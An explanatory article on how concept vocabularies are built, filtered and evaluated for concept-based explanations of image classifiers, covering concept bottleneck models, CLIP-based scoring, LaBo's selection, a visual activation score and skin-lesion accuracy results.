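# Choosing the concept vocabulary for concept-based explanations of image classifiers

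## What is a concept vocabulary, and what does it do in an explanation?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a deep neural network, that assigns a picture to a class, such as a bird species, a grade of arthritis, or "melanoma" or "harmless mole". It computes the class from the pixels through thousands of intermediate numbers that people can't interpret. A concept-based explanation restates the decision in terms people already use. For a photograph of a skin lesion, the explanation might be "melanoma, chiefly because of the irregular border". Doctors and engineers want such explanations because a classifier can be right for bad reasons, and its accuracy alone doesn't show this.

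In this field, a concept is a property with a name. Most methods start from a concept vocabulary, also called a "concept set" or "concept bank", which is a fixed list of words or phrases from which they compose every explanation. The size of the list varies widely. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used 10 clinical variables for knee X-rays and 112 attributes for birds, while *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used 4,505 phrases for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Explanations can only use concepts on the list, so if "irregular border" is missing, no explanation will mention the border, however heavily the decision depends on it.

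Specialists or a language model can write the list of concepts, and its users can then tailor it. They can keep only visual concepts, which a viewer can judge from the image alone, such as "dark brown patch", and remove non-visual ones such as "may require surgery". They can also adopt domain concepts, the terms that specialists use when they judge such images, such as "atypical pigment network" for melanoma. The effect of either choice depends on how the explanation method converts the phrases into numbers and where it uses those numbers.

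### From a phrase to a score

Every method needs a concept score, a number for how strongly a concept is present in an image. Koh and colleagues trained a network to predict these scores from images that people had labelled concept by concept, which is expensive. Many later methods instead use CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

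CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers that one can treat as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. In training, the researchers took batches of pictures with their captions, about 400 million pairs in all, computed the similarity of every picture in a batch with every caption in it, and adjusted both networks so that true pairs came out high and mismatched pairs low. A photograph of a puppy and its caption end up pointing in roughly the same direction. Write E(x) for the vector of image x and T(t) for the vector of phrase t. The score is then the cosine of the angle between them:

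$$\text{score}(x,t) = \frac{E(x)\cdot T(t)}{\|E(x)\|\,\|T(t)\|}$$

Someone can type "dark brown patch" and get a score for every image in the collection, without anyone having to label the images. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

A concept's score depends on the exact wording of its phrase, so Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, put each phrase into several templates such as "a photo of …" and averaged the resulting vectors. They also report that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negations, which is a problem for vocabularies with phrases like "no visible hair". Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, which is known as the modality gap. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision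 Models*, correct for this by subtracting the average from each kind of vector. Another common step is to standardise each concept's scores, rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images. A score of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the concept's average.

Corrections of this sort don't change the fact that CLIP returns a score for any string. "Has a loud call" gets a cosine similarity with a photograph of a bird just as "yellow belly" does, and the score doesn't indicate which of the two a viewer could check in the photograph.

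### A vocabulary inside the classifier

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the vocabulary is part of the classifier. Koh and colleagues describe a function g that maps the image to one score per concept, and a function f that maps those scores to the class. The prediction is f(g(x)), and f receives no information about the image except these scores. Earlier models of this kind, from around 2009, were less accurate than ordinary networks, but the newer ones came close. On knee X-rays, the best bottleneck had an error of 0.418, against 0.441 for a standard network. On pictures of 200 bird species, it misclassified 19.9%, against 17.5%. Users can also correct individual scores. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact can overwrite that score, and the model recomputes the grade.

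Oikarinen and colleagues removed the need for concept labels. They learned a linear projection from an existing network's features to one output per concept, and trained each output to rise and fall with CLIP's score for the phrase naming that concept. They then added a linear last layer with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, few enough for a person to read. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 72.0%.

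With a linear last layer the explanation is arithmetic. The model's total for class k, called the logit, is

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j$$

where s_j is the score of concept j, w_kj is the weight that links it to the class, and b_k is a constant. Each product w_kj s_j is that concept's contribution. The class with the highest total wins. If someone drops a phrase from the vocabulary, the last layer loses an input, and if someone adds a phrase, it gains one. Either way the weights need refitting, and some images may change class.

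(The name "post-hoc CBM" invites confusion here. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study this family, which keeps a trained network's features frozen but computes the class with a new last layer that receives only concept scores. The vocabulary is inside the classifier there too.)

Suppose a CBM for skin lesions has two concepts, "irregular border" and "blue-white veil" (dermatologists' term for a bluish area under a whitish haze). Their weights for melanoma are 0.9 and 1.5 respectively, and their standardised scores for one image are 1.2 and 0.8.

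| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 |

The veil contributes more than the border, despite its lower score, because its weight is larger. A dermatologist who sees no veil in the image can change its score to −0.5. The veil's contribution then drops from 1.20 to −0.75, and the sum of the two contributions falls from 2.28 to 0.33, which may well be enough to change the diagnosis.

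Suppose we replace "blue-white veil" with "common in older adults" and the score and weight stay the same. The sum does not change, and the new phrase contributes 1.20 and heads the explanation. But a close-up of a lesion cannot show how common such lesions are in any age group, so it is unclear what the 0.8 measures. It may reflect wrinkled skin around the lesion, a general likeness to pictures whose captions mention old people, or the blue-white veil itself under the wrong name, and the explanation gives no way to tell which. The dermatologist cannot correct the score either. Knowing that the patient is 24 would not settle what it should be, because the phrase is a claim about a population and the image shows one lesion.

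Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) note in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* that popular concept bottleneck models (CBMs) that rely on models like CLIP include irrelevant and non-visual concepts, and that these concepts still affect the CBMs' decisions.

### A vocabulary applied from outside

Many classifiers learned their task without concepts, and their owners may not want to replace them. A post-hoc explanation describes such a classifier without changing it, so changing the vocabulary changes only the description. If the lesion classifier in the example were an ordinary network, replacing the veil with the phrase about older adults would make the explanation worse but leave the diagnosis the same.

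The older way to produce such explanations uses example pictures. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let an analyst define "striped" by collecting photographs of striped things, sometimes only 30, along with a set of random photographs. They ran both sets through the network, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. To test whether stripes matter to "zebra", they took the derivative of the zebra logit along this vector, which measures how the logit changes as the activations move slightly towards "striped". The concept's score for the class is the share of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so they repeated the training,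 typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and kept only concepts whose scores were consistent across runs. The method works for any concept that someone can illustrate, but each new concept in the vocabulary needs a new collection of images.

Moayeri and colleagues replaced the pictures with text. The obstacle is that an ordinary network's features, f(x), lie in a different space from CLIP's vectors, so a cosine between the two means nothing. Their method, Text-To-Concept, fits an affine map (a matrix W plus a constant vector b) that predicts CLIP's image vector from the classifier's features:

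$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|W f(x) + b - E(x)\big\|^2$$

D is a set of training images, here ImageNet's, and the expression is the average squared distance between the predicted vector and the true one. Fitting W and b this way is linear regression and uses no labels or captions. Once they are fitted, W f(x) + b lies in CLIP's space, and its cosine with T(t) gives a score for any phrase t. The researchers chose an affine map because a more flexible one might alter the meaning of the features. A new phrase needs no further training, so an analyst can try many vocabularies with almost no extra computation.

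The fit is good enough to be useful. Moayeri and colleagues tested it on a dataset with 28 annotated attributes, using a ResNet-50, a standard network trained only on ImageNet classes. An image with a given attribute scored higher for it than an image without it about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But most of the networks they tried recognised digits barely better than chance, perhaps because recognising digits is of little use on ImageNet. So the scores for a clearly visible concept can still be worthless if the classifier's features don't encode it.

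The opposite failure, where the features contain information that the decision never uses, is harder to notice. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, show a photograph that a network classified as "cat" and for which Text-To-Concept returned "cushions", though the cushions may have had nothing to do with the classification. Their own method finds the neurons that contribute most to the prediction and translates only what those neurons encode. Canizales and colleagues fit the same affine map as Moayeri's group, then erase concepts from the features to see whether the predicted class changes. Without a step like these, a post-hoc explanation describes the image more than it explains the prediction.

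### Four things that "better" can mean

When a paper reports a better explanation or vocabulary, "better" may refer to any of four quantities. Grounding is the degree to which a concept's score depends on the part or property of the image that the words name. For example, grounding is poor if the score for "irregular border" doesn't change when someone smooths the lesion's edge. Class accuracy is how often the predicted class is right. Concept accuracy is how often the concepts reported for an image are present, according to annotators. Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation reflects what the classifier's output depends on. Usage varies, and Schmalwasser and colleagues call concepts "faithful" when they match the true concepts in the images, which is closer to concept accuracy as defined here.

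Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a CBM can have high class accuracy even when its concepts mean nothing. Suppose a network's features vary in only m independent directions. If we replace the vocabulary with K random directions, where K is at least m, and use the features' projections onto them as "concept scores", we have at least as many equations as unknowns. A suitable last layer can then solve for the original features and reproduce the original predictions exactly, whatever words we attach to the random directions. The proof assumes that the features lie in a flat subspace, which is only roughly true of real networks, but random projections also reached competitive accuracy in the experiments.

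High concept accuracy also doesn't show that a network bases its concept predictions on the right evidence. For their bird data, Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". This is a sensible repair, but a network can then recognise a crow by its beak and predict its wing colour correctly without using the wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept predictions back to the image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) likewise describes a hidden failure of CBMs in which concept predictions are accurate but lack the right internal evidence.

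In a CBM with a linear last layer, the concepts' contributions add up to the logit, so the explanation is faithful to the step from scores to class. This doesn't guarantee that each score measures only the concept it is named after. Debole and colleagues give the example of a classifier of celebrity photographs in which the score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team name helps to predict "male". Researchers call this information leakage, and it makes the word "young" misleading even though the contributions still add up exactly.

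Optimizing for class accuracy can even make the concepts worse. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) breaks CLIP's predictions down into contributions from a list of concepts. One setting in the method controls how much weight goes to reproducing CLIP's predictions relative to keeping each concept close to CLIP's vector for the phrase that names it. Raising this setting from 1 to 100 increased accuracy on one benchmark only from 69.9% to 70.6%, but it brought concepts unrelated to the image into the explanations.

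Even so, most published gains are in class accuracy. Debole and colleagues say this about CBMs that use models like CLIP, and when they tested three such designs on three datasets, the models often reached the right class from poor concepts. Researchers report class accuracy partly because every classification benchmark includes class labels, whereas very few real-world datasets include concept labels, as Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters*. To report concept accuracy on most datasets, researchers would first have to pay someone to annotate the images.

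## Where do concept lists come from, and how are concepts that cannot be seen removed?

Early concept bottleneck models used vocabularies that people wrote by hand. Since about 2022, many researchers have had a language model write the list instead, which produces thousands of phrases cheaply. Some of these phrases describe things that no photograph can show, such as a bird's call or the usual treatment for a disease. Researchers have therefore developed filters, most of which use CLIP's scores to decide which phrases to keep.

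### Sources of candidate concepts

A list written by people is usually short and concrete. The bird attributes that Koh and colleagues used, such as "hooked seabird beak", "striped wing" and "buff belly", mostly pair a body part with a colour, pattern or shape. Debole and colleagues, who reprint the list, treated it as the gold standard in their own tests. Such lists still have doubtful entries. "Very small size" is hard to judge from a close-up with nothing for scale, and the attributes for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, include "Attractive", which is a matter of taste. The main drawback is the labour, because every new task needs its own list, written by people who know the subject well.

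Concepts can come from an existing reference work such as ConceptNet, a database that links everyday words to related words and phrases. A program can look up a class name and collect the entries linked to it. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this works well only for fairly common single words. For "great white shark", they had to look up "great", "white" and "shark" separately. On the 200 bird species, which have names like "Groove-billed Ani", a model using ConceptNet's phrases was 2.19% accurate, compared with 74.31% for a model using phrases from a language model.

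*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) tried taking concepts from Wikipedia sentences and from definitions in WordNet, a dictionary-like database. When trained on all of ImageNet's training images, classifiers using these concepts were within about 0.1 percentage points of the accuracy reached with a language model's phrases. But many of the Wikipedia and WordNet concepts had almost the same vectors as the class names, so they tended to restate the class instead of describing it. Human judges also found that they described the images less accurately than the language model's phrases did.

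Both groups preferred GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In three separate requests for each class, Oikarinen and colleagues asked it for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses (the broader categories it belongs to). They included two worked examples so that GPT-3 answered with short lists, and they ran each request twice. For "beerglass", the features included "a tall, cylindrical shape" and "a sturdy base". They deliberately included scenery by asking about surroundings, which is presumably how "a road" and "the sea" became candidates for recognising vehicles and animals.

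For their method, LaBo, Yang and colleagues asked a language model only about how each class looks. They used five prompts, which covered what the class looks like, its appearance, its colour, its pattern and its shape. They collected 500 sentences per class, which took about five minutes and cost about 20 cents. A smaller language model, which they had trained on 500 annotated sentences, then cut the sentences into short phrases, so that "The hen is brown and has a white chest" became "brown" and "white chest".

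The weakness of this approach is that the prompt gave GPT-3 only the class name. When Yang and colleagues prompted it with the names of two flowers, "bird of paradise" and "bishop of llandaff", it produced descriptions of birds and bishops. Adding the general category to the prompt, as in "bishop of llandaff flower", resolved many of these confusions but not all of them. A larger version of GPT-3 helped mainly when labelled images were scarce. With one image per class, ImageNet accuracy was 51.1% with phrases from the largest version and 43.1% with phrases from the smallest, but with all the images the difference disappeared.

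Two more recent methods use images to find concepts. *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes common English words and keeps the ones that match pictures of each class. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) finds recurring directions in an image encoder's vectors and has language models name them from captions of the pictures whose vectors point most strongly along each direction. Naming directions afterwards is a drawback for anyone who wants to customise the vocabulary. Debole and colleagues left one such method, DN-CBM, out of their comparison because it doesn't let users fix the list in advance.

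### What the lists contain

Debole and colleagues collected invalid concepts from the bird vocabularies of three published methods, and two things about their examples are striking. The phrases are sometimes bizarre, and they come from the final lists, so every one of them had already passed its method's filters. The table below adds phrases about flowers from Yang and colleagues and phrases about skin lesions from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification*. (This is a different group from the one that introduced concept activation vectors.)

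| Problem | Examples | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | "loud, rasping voice"; "song is a trill" | Birds |
| Unrelated subject | "a Mohs hardness of 10"; "a trackpad or mouse" | Birds |
| Origin of a name | "named after anna mary robertson, better known as grandma moses" | Birds |
| Opinion | "adds color and life to our forests" | Birds |
| Scientific family | "member of the nymphaeaceae family" | Flowers |
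| Medical background | "others may require medical or surgical treatment"; "considered to be low-risk" | Skin lesions |
| Sentence fragment | "at least one in their lifetime" | Skin lesions |

A Mohs hardness of 10 is the hardness of diamond and doesn't help identify a bird. Most of the other phrases are more reasonable, and many are true. Some birds' songs are trills, and water lilies belong to the family Nymphaeaceae. Checking facts would not remove these phrases, so a separate test is needed for whether a concept is visible. Some phrases are neither visible nor true. For example, one of LaBo's phrases for the Barberton daisy gives the dandelion's scientific name as the daisy's.

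VLG-CBM uses an object detector to draw a box around each concept in the training images, then uses the boxes to discard poor matches. Its list still includes a sound, "a loud caw", perhaps because the detector drew the box around the crow.

These phrases also influence the classifiers' predictions. In LaBo's model for flowers, the three most heavily weighted phrases for the water lily include its family and its appearance in paintings of ponds. Kim and colleagues show a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, that LaBo misclassified. The phrase that counted most towards the correct class was "early detection and treatment of skin lesions can help prevent skin cancer".

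### Rules for wording and for weak matches

Oikarinen and colleagues apply five rules in sequence to remove concepts. They report what each rule removed from a list of 177 candidates for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs in ten classes of vehicles and animals.

| Rule: remove a phrase if it | Examples removed | Phrases left |
|---|---|---|
| Has more than 30 characters | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" | 174 |
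| Has a similarity above 0.85 to a class name | "a cat", "a plane", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Has a similarity above 0.9 to another concept | "a street" (too close to "a road") | 154 |
| Has weak CLIP scores on the training images | "legs", "a mechanic", "passengers" | 147 |
| Has a bottleneck output that follows CLIP poorly | "a bed", "a house", "a wheel" | 142 |

Similarity here is the cosine between the vectors of two phrases. The method combines the cosines from CLIP's text encoder and a general sentence encoder to account for both visual and verbal likeness. The rule about class names prevents explanations such as "this is a cat because it is a cat".

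To remove weak matches, the researchers average each phrase's five highest CLIP scores in the training set and drop the phrase if the average is below 0.25 for CIFAR-10 or 0.28 for ImageNet. The cut-offs differ because CLIP gives lower scores to low-resolution pictures and because larger datasets tend to have higher top scores. The last rule applies once the network has learned an output for each concept. The researchers standardise that output and CLIP's score over the validation images, cube both so that strong matches count for more, and drop the concept if the cosine between them is below 0.45. They set all these cut-offs largely by trial and error.

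None of the five rules tests whether a phrase describes something visible. The rule about weak scores comes closest, but it wrongly removed "legs" and "long legs" from a vocabulary for pictures that include horses and deer. It also kept "loud, rasping voice" on the bird list, presumably because those words match a photograph of a noisy bird quite well in CLIP's space. The last rule can't catch such a phrase either, because it only checks that the network's output follows CLIP's score, whatever that score reflects.

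The rules are good at tidying the list. On ImageNet they reduced 9,087 candidates to 4,380. With only the rule against near-duplicates switched off, 6,515 remained. On CIFAR-10, without any filtering, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". Oikarinen and colleagues designed the rules to make the model smaller and easier to read. They expected a slight loss of accuracy, but accuracy hardly changed.

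### LaBo's selection by discriminability and coverage

LaBo also begins by checking the wording of its candidate phrases. It replaces any class name in a phrase with the general category, so "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" becomes "leaves of the flower are long and narrow". It deletes phrases that contain all the words of a class name in a different order, such as "a cake made of carrot" for carrot cake.

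This still leaves far too many phrases per class, and Yang and colleagues choose among them by maximising a score for the whole selection. Let S_y be the candidates for class y and C_y the phrases selected from them, 50 by default. With T(c) for CLIP's vector of phrase c, as before, the score is

$$F(C_y) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) \;+\; \beta \sum_{c_1 \in S_y} \max_{c_2 \in C_y} \cos\big(T(c_1), T(c_2)\big)$$

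The first sum measures discriminability, the second measures coverage, and the constants α and β set their relative importance.

D(c) is high for a phrase that matches few classes. To compute it, take the average CLIP score of the phrase over the training images of each class, written Sim(y, c), and divide by the total over all classes to get shares that add up to 1:

$$p(y \mid c) = \frac{\text{Sim}(y,c)}{\sum_{y'} \text{Sim}(y',c)}, \qquad D(c) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid c)\, \log p(y' \mid c)$$

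This is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a quantity is spread. Suppose there are three classes of skin lesion, and "blue-white veil" has an average score of 0.30 for melanoma and 0.15 for each of the other two. The shares are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and D is about −1.04. If "brown" averages 0.20 for every class, each share is a third and D is about −1.10, the lowest possible value with three classes. "Blue-white veil" is therefore the better candidate. A phrase that matched only one class would reach the maximum of 0.

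D(c) depends on how concentrated the matches are, but not on which class they fall in. If GPT-3 wrote a phrase for melanoma but CLIP matches it only with harmless moles, the phrase gets the same high D as if CLIP had matched it only with melanoma.

The coverage term keeps the selected phrases from repeating each other. It is the sum, over all candidates in S_y, of each candidate's similarity to the closest selected phrase. Once "brown wings" is selected, adding "wings that are brown" barely changes the sum, while adding "yellow belly" raises it because the candidates about bellies now have a closer match. The gain from adding any phrase never increases as the selection grows, a property called submodularity. A greedy procedure that repeatedly adds the phrase that raises F most therefore achieves a value of F within a constant factor of the best possible.

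Neither term excludes phrases about invisible things. Captions of crow photographs may well mention cawing, and if they do, CLIP will match "a loud caw" with crows and the phrase will have a high D. Selecting such phrases can even increase coverage, since it counts all the candidates. If GPT-3 wrote forty phrases about a bird's song, selecting one raises F because the other thirty-nine are then closer to a selected phrase.

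Yang and colleagues' own evaluation suggests that the selection removes few non-visual phrases. They sampled 20 classes from each of 11 datasets (or all the classes if there were fewer), took the five most heavily weighted phrases for each class, and paid three people to judge each phrase. On average, the judges marked 4.8% of these phrases as non-visual, compared with 5.6% of phrases picked at random from the candidates. They also called 8.0% of LaBo's phrases nonsensical and said that 10.2% contained words they didn't know.

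### The visual activation score

Kim and colleagues added a term to LaBo that is meant to measure visibility directly. Their idea is that if a phrase describes something visible, its CLIP score should vary from picture to picture, because some pictures show the thing and others don't. If the phrase describes nothing visible, the score should stay roughly the same. The visual activation score V(c) is the standard deviation of a phrase's CLIP scores over a set X of images. Writing s(x, c) for the score of phrase c on image x, and s̄(c) for the average of these scores over X:

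$$V(c) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \big(s(x,c) - \bar{s}(c)\big)^2}$$

Here is the calculation for two phrases and four images, with invented scores.

| Phrase | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean | V(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dark brown patch" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.260 | 0.051 |
| "may require surgery" | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.255 | 0.005 |

For "dark brown patch", the scores differ from their mean by −0.06, 0.04, −0.04 and 0.06. The mean of the squared differences is 0.0026, and its square root, V(c), is about 0.051. For "may require surgery", every score is 0.005 away from the mean, so V(c) is 0.005. The two phrases have almost the same mean score, so a filter that used only mean scores could hardly separate them, but V(c) is about ten times higher for "dark brown patch".

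Computing V(c) requires no labels, unlike LaBo's D(c), where Sim(y, c) depends on a single image if each class has only one labelled example. Kim and colleagues computed V(c) separately on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 magnified photographs of skin lesions, on 10,000 everyday photographs from ImageNet, and on 10,000 from COCO, another general collection. In their tests on skin lesions, accuracy held steady or rose with each of the three image sets.

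They don't use V(c) as a cut-off. They add it to LaBo's score with a weight γ:

$$F'(C_y) = F(C_y) + \gamma \sum_{c \in C_y} V(c)$$

A phrase with a low V(c) can therefore still enter the vocabulary if its discriminability and coverage are high enough. How often this happens depends on γ.

Kim and colleagues list the five phrases with the highest V(c) and the five with the lowest. The lowest five are all non-visual, and include "may not become apparent for years" and "considered to be low-risk". Four of the highest five describe colour, shape or borders, for example "dark brown or black mole with irregular borders". The other, "nose, ears, lips, and hands", lists body parts where a lesion might appear, but a magnified photograph of a lesion will seldom show a nose. CLIP's score for this phrase clearly varies between images, but it is hard to say why.

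The main weakness of V(c) is that it measures variation in CLIP's output, which can vary for reasons that have little to do with the phrase's meaning. If images 2 and 4 in the earlier example happen to show wrinkled skin, CLIP might give "common in older adults" scores of 0.21, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.30, which makes V(c) about 0.045. That is nearly as high as for "dark brown patch", and any non-visual phrase that correlates with something visible can pass in the same way.

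V(c) can also be too low for a perfectly visible concept. Suppose a sign raises the CLIP score by 0.10 wherever it appears and has no effect elsewhere. If a fraction p of the images show it, the standard deviation is

$$V(c) = 0.10\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is 0.050 for a sign in half the images but only 0.010 for a sign in one image in a hundred, which is not far above the value for "may require surgery". A rare sign can be decisive in a diagnosis, but this term gives it very little support.

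Long phrases are also a problem because they can combine visible and invisible content. After Kim and colleagues added V(c), the model correctly classified the basal cell carcinoma mentioned earlier, and the new leading phrases mention red skin and darker colour. But one of them begins "a type of skin cancer that typically appears as" before describing a small, pearly-white bump. The bump may be what makes the score vary, but the explanation is still partly circular, because it justifies classifying the lesion as cancer by saying that it matches a type of skin cancer.

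### Starting from images

LaBo, Oikarinen's rules and V(c), which date from 2022 and 2023, all filter phrases that GPT-3 generated without access to the images. The pipelines from He's and Gong's groups use images to propose the concepts as well.

He and colleagues wanted to avoid non-visual phrases and long ones, because when a phrase with several attributes matches a picture, it is unclear which attribute matched. They build short phrases by rule from the 10,000 most common English words. An adjective can be paired with a noun, as in "white fur", and a linking expression such as "has a" or "made of" can go before the pair. They remove any phrase that contains a class name. They don't use a language model, so no phrase comes from an encyclopaedia-style description of the class.

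The filter works one class at a time. The program searches 200,000 unlabelled ImageNet photographs for those whose CLIP vectors lie closest to the vector of the class name. It adds randomly cropped and rotated copies so that small details can match too. For each image, it finds the five phrases with the highest CLIP scores, then counts how often each phrase appears in these top fives. It keeps the 500 most frequent phrases for that class. He and colleagues reason that non-visual phrases will drop out because they match images weakly, and irrelevant phrases because they match too few images.

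The resulting phrases are much shorter than LaBo's. For the ice bear, LaBo's leading phrases include "very important bear", while He and colleagues get "white bear", "white enclosure" and "white animal". But "white enclosure" describes the zoo rather than the bear, and "white bear" comes close to restating the class, which a ban on exact class names can't prevent. For the brambling, a kind of finch, the leading phrases are "black head", "brown back" and "common bird". A photograph of a bird can't show how common it is. A phrase like "common bird" could score fairly high on every bird picture, and a count of top-five appearances would then favour it. V(c) would disfavour it, because a score that is high everywhere has a low standard deviation.

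The starting word list also limits what the filter can select. When He and colleagues removed the words that can describe food from their list, accuracy on a food dataset fell from 92.8% to 86.3%. With only the food words, accuracy was 92.4%, so the filter was evidently selecting most of the useful words from the general list already.

Gong and colleagues start from the image encoder. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each CLIP image vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. To name a direction, they give the 20 images that score highest on it to Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a language model that also accepts pictures. For most datasets, they prompt it to identify the object and list the visual features that lead to its answer. They then prompt it to summarize the appearance without the name. They use another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to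 propose ten phrases for what the 20 summaries have in common. They instruct it to avoid lists of alternatives and openings such as "presence of", and a program replaces any remaining class names with the general category.

DeepSeek-V3 then rates every candidate from 1 to 10, and only phrases rated above 6 are kept. According to the prompt, a good concept describes detailed characteristics, separates the classes and is visually identifiable. The model should also avoid shortcuts such as an unrelated background. The prompt also contains a request for "subjective" features and a warning against "objective evaluation", which looks like a mistake, since the reverse would make more sense.

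From the surviving phrases, Gong and colleagues select a set C from which they can rebuild the image vectors as accurately as possible. With E(x) for the vector of image x, they look for the set that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\beta_i} \Big\| E(x_i) - \sum_{c \in C} \beta_{ic}\, T(c) \Big\|^2$$

Each β is the amount of a phrase's vector used to represent an image. A greedy procedure adds one phrase at a time and skips any phrase whose vector is a combination of those already selected. Unlike LaBo's discriminability score, this selection doesn't need class labels. But it has no term for visibility, so earlier steps have to keep out non-visual phrases. After selection, the model uses the phrases' vectors and no longer uses the directions used to find them. A badly chosen phrase therefore changes the classifier's inputs as well as the label a reader sees.

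Proposing phrases from descriptions of pictures shifts the list towards appearance. For melanoma, the leading phrases include "darker brown center" and "brownish-red patch and white surrounding area", and none concern treatment or risk. The language models still make mistakes. One of the leading phrases for the passion flower mentions the "Passiflora genus", the class name in Latin, and "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" is an odd description of a Tibetan terrier. Gong and colleagues warn that general-purpose models may lack the vocabulary to describe skin tumours precisely.

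They ask DeepSeek-V3 to rate each concept's visibility, whereas the earlier filters relied on CLIP's scores. A language model can identify "loud, rasping voice" as a sound, however well CLIP matches the phrase to pictures of crows. But DeepSeek-V3 rates the text without the images, so it can judge whether a person could see a feature in a suitable photograph but cannot check whether CLIP's score for the phrase depends on that feature.

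## Does a visual-only vocabulary tie explanations more closely to the image?

A filter for visual concepts removes phrases that no photograph could support, but the remaining phrases may still get their scores from the wrong part of the image. Most experiments with these filters don't test this, because they measure class accuracy. A few studies come closer to measuring grounding by asking people to check CLIP's best matches, or by comparing scores with parts that annotators have marked in the images, and their results are much less encouraging.

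### Class accuracy on skin lesions

Kim and colleagues tested their visual activation score, V(c), on HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesion images in seven classes, including melanoma and ordinary moles. They reran LaBo as a baseline, then added V(c) to its selection score. They trained each version on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class, and on the whole training set. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a linear classifier that uses CLIP's image features directly, without concepts.

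The table gives class accuracy in percent. The last two rows are the figures Yang and colleagues originally published for the same dataset.

| Labelled images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo, rerun | 36.5 | 44.9 | 44.5 | 43.0 | 58.5 | 80.8 |
| LaBo with V(c) from skin images | 53.2 | 45.4 | 47.4 | 46.1 | 61.4 | 81.0 |
| LaBo with V(c) from ImageNet | 48.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 80.9 |
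| LaBo with V(c) from COCO | 47.7 | 45.4 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 62.3 | 80.8 |
| Linear probe, rerun | 44.4 | 58.5 | 44.9 | 49.0 | 61.5 | 82.5 |
| LaBo, original | 36.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 81.4 |
| Linear probe, original | 33.1 | 55.3 | 44.5 | 48.3 | 61.7 | 83.2 |

With V(c) computed on skin images, accuracy rose at every sample size, by 16.7 points with one image per class, 2.9 points with sixteen and 0.2 points with all the data. Kim and colleagues say the gain was large with few images because V(c), unlike LaBo's discriminability score, doesn't depend on labelled images.

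That explanation is plausible, but the few-shot results are too noisy to rely on. The model with V(c) did worse with two, four or eight images per class than with one, and the linear probe's accuracy fell from 58.5% with two images to 44.9% with four. The paper gives no error bars, but the linear probe's results give a rough idea of how large they might be. Its accuracy with one image per class was 33.1% in the original experiment and 44.4% in the rerun, an 11-point difference with no change of vocabulary. With eight images, LaBo's original accuracy of 52.0% is also well above the 46.1% that the rerun reached with V(c) from skin images.

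The 0.2-point gain with all the data is too small to distinguish from variation between training runs. When He and colleagues trained LaBo three times on the same dataset, they found a standard deviation of 0.55 points, more than twice the gain. Kim and colleagues also changed LaBo's weights for discriminability and coverage, and don't say whether the rerun baseline used the new values, so some of the improvement may come from that change.

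About 67% of the images in HAM10000 show ordinary moles, so a program that always answered "mole" would be right more often than any of the few-shot models in the table. Those models learned from equal numbers of images per class, so they can't exploit this imbalance. Their accuracy depends heavily on how many of the moles they recognise, which may be one reason it fluctuates.

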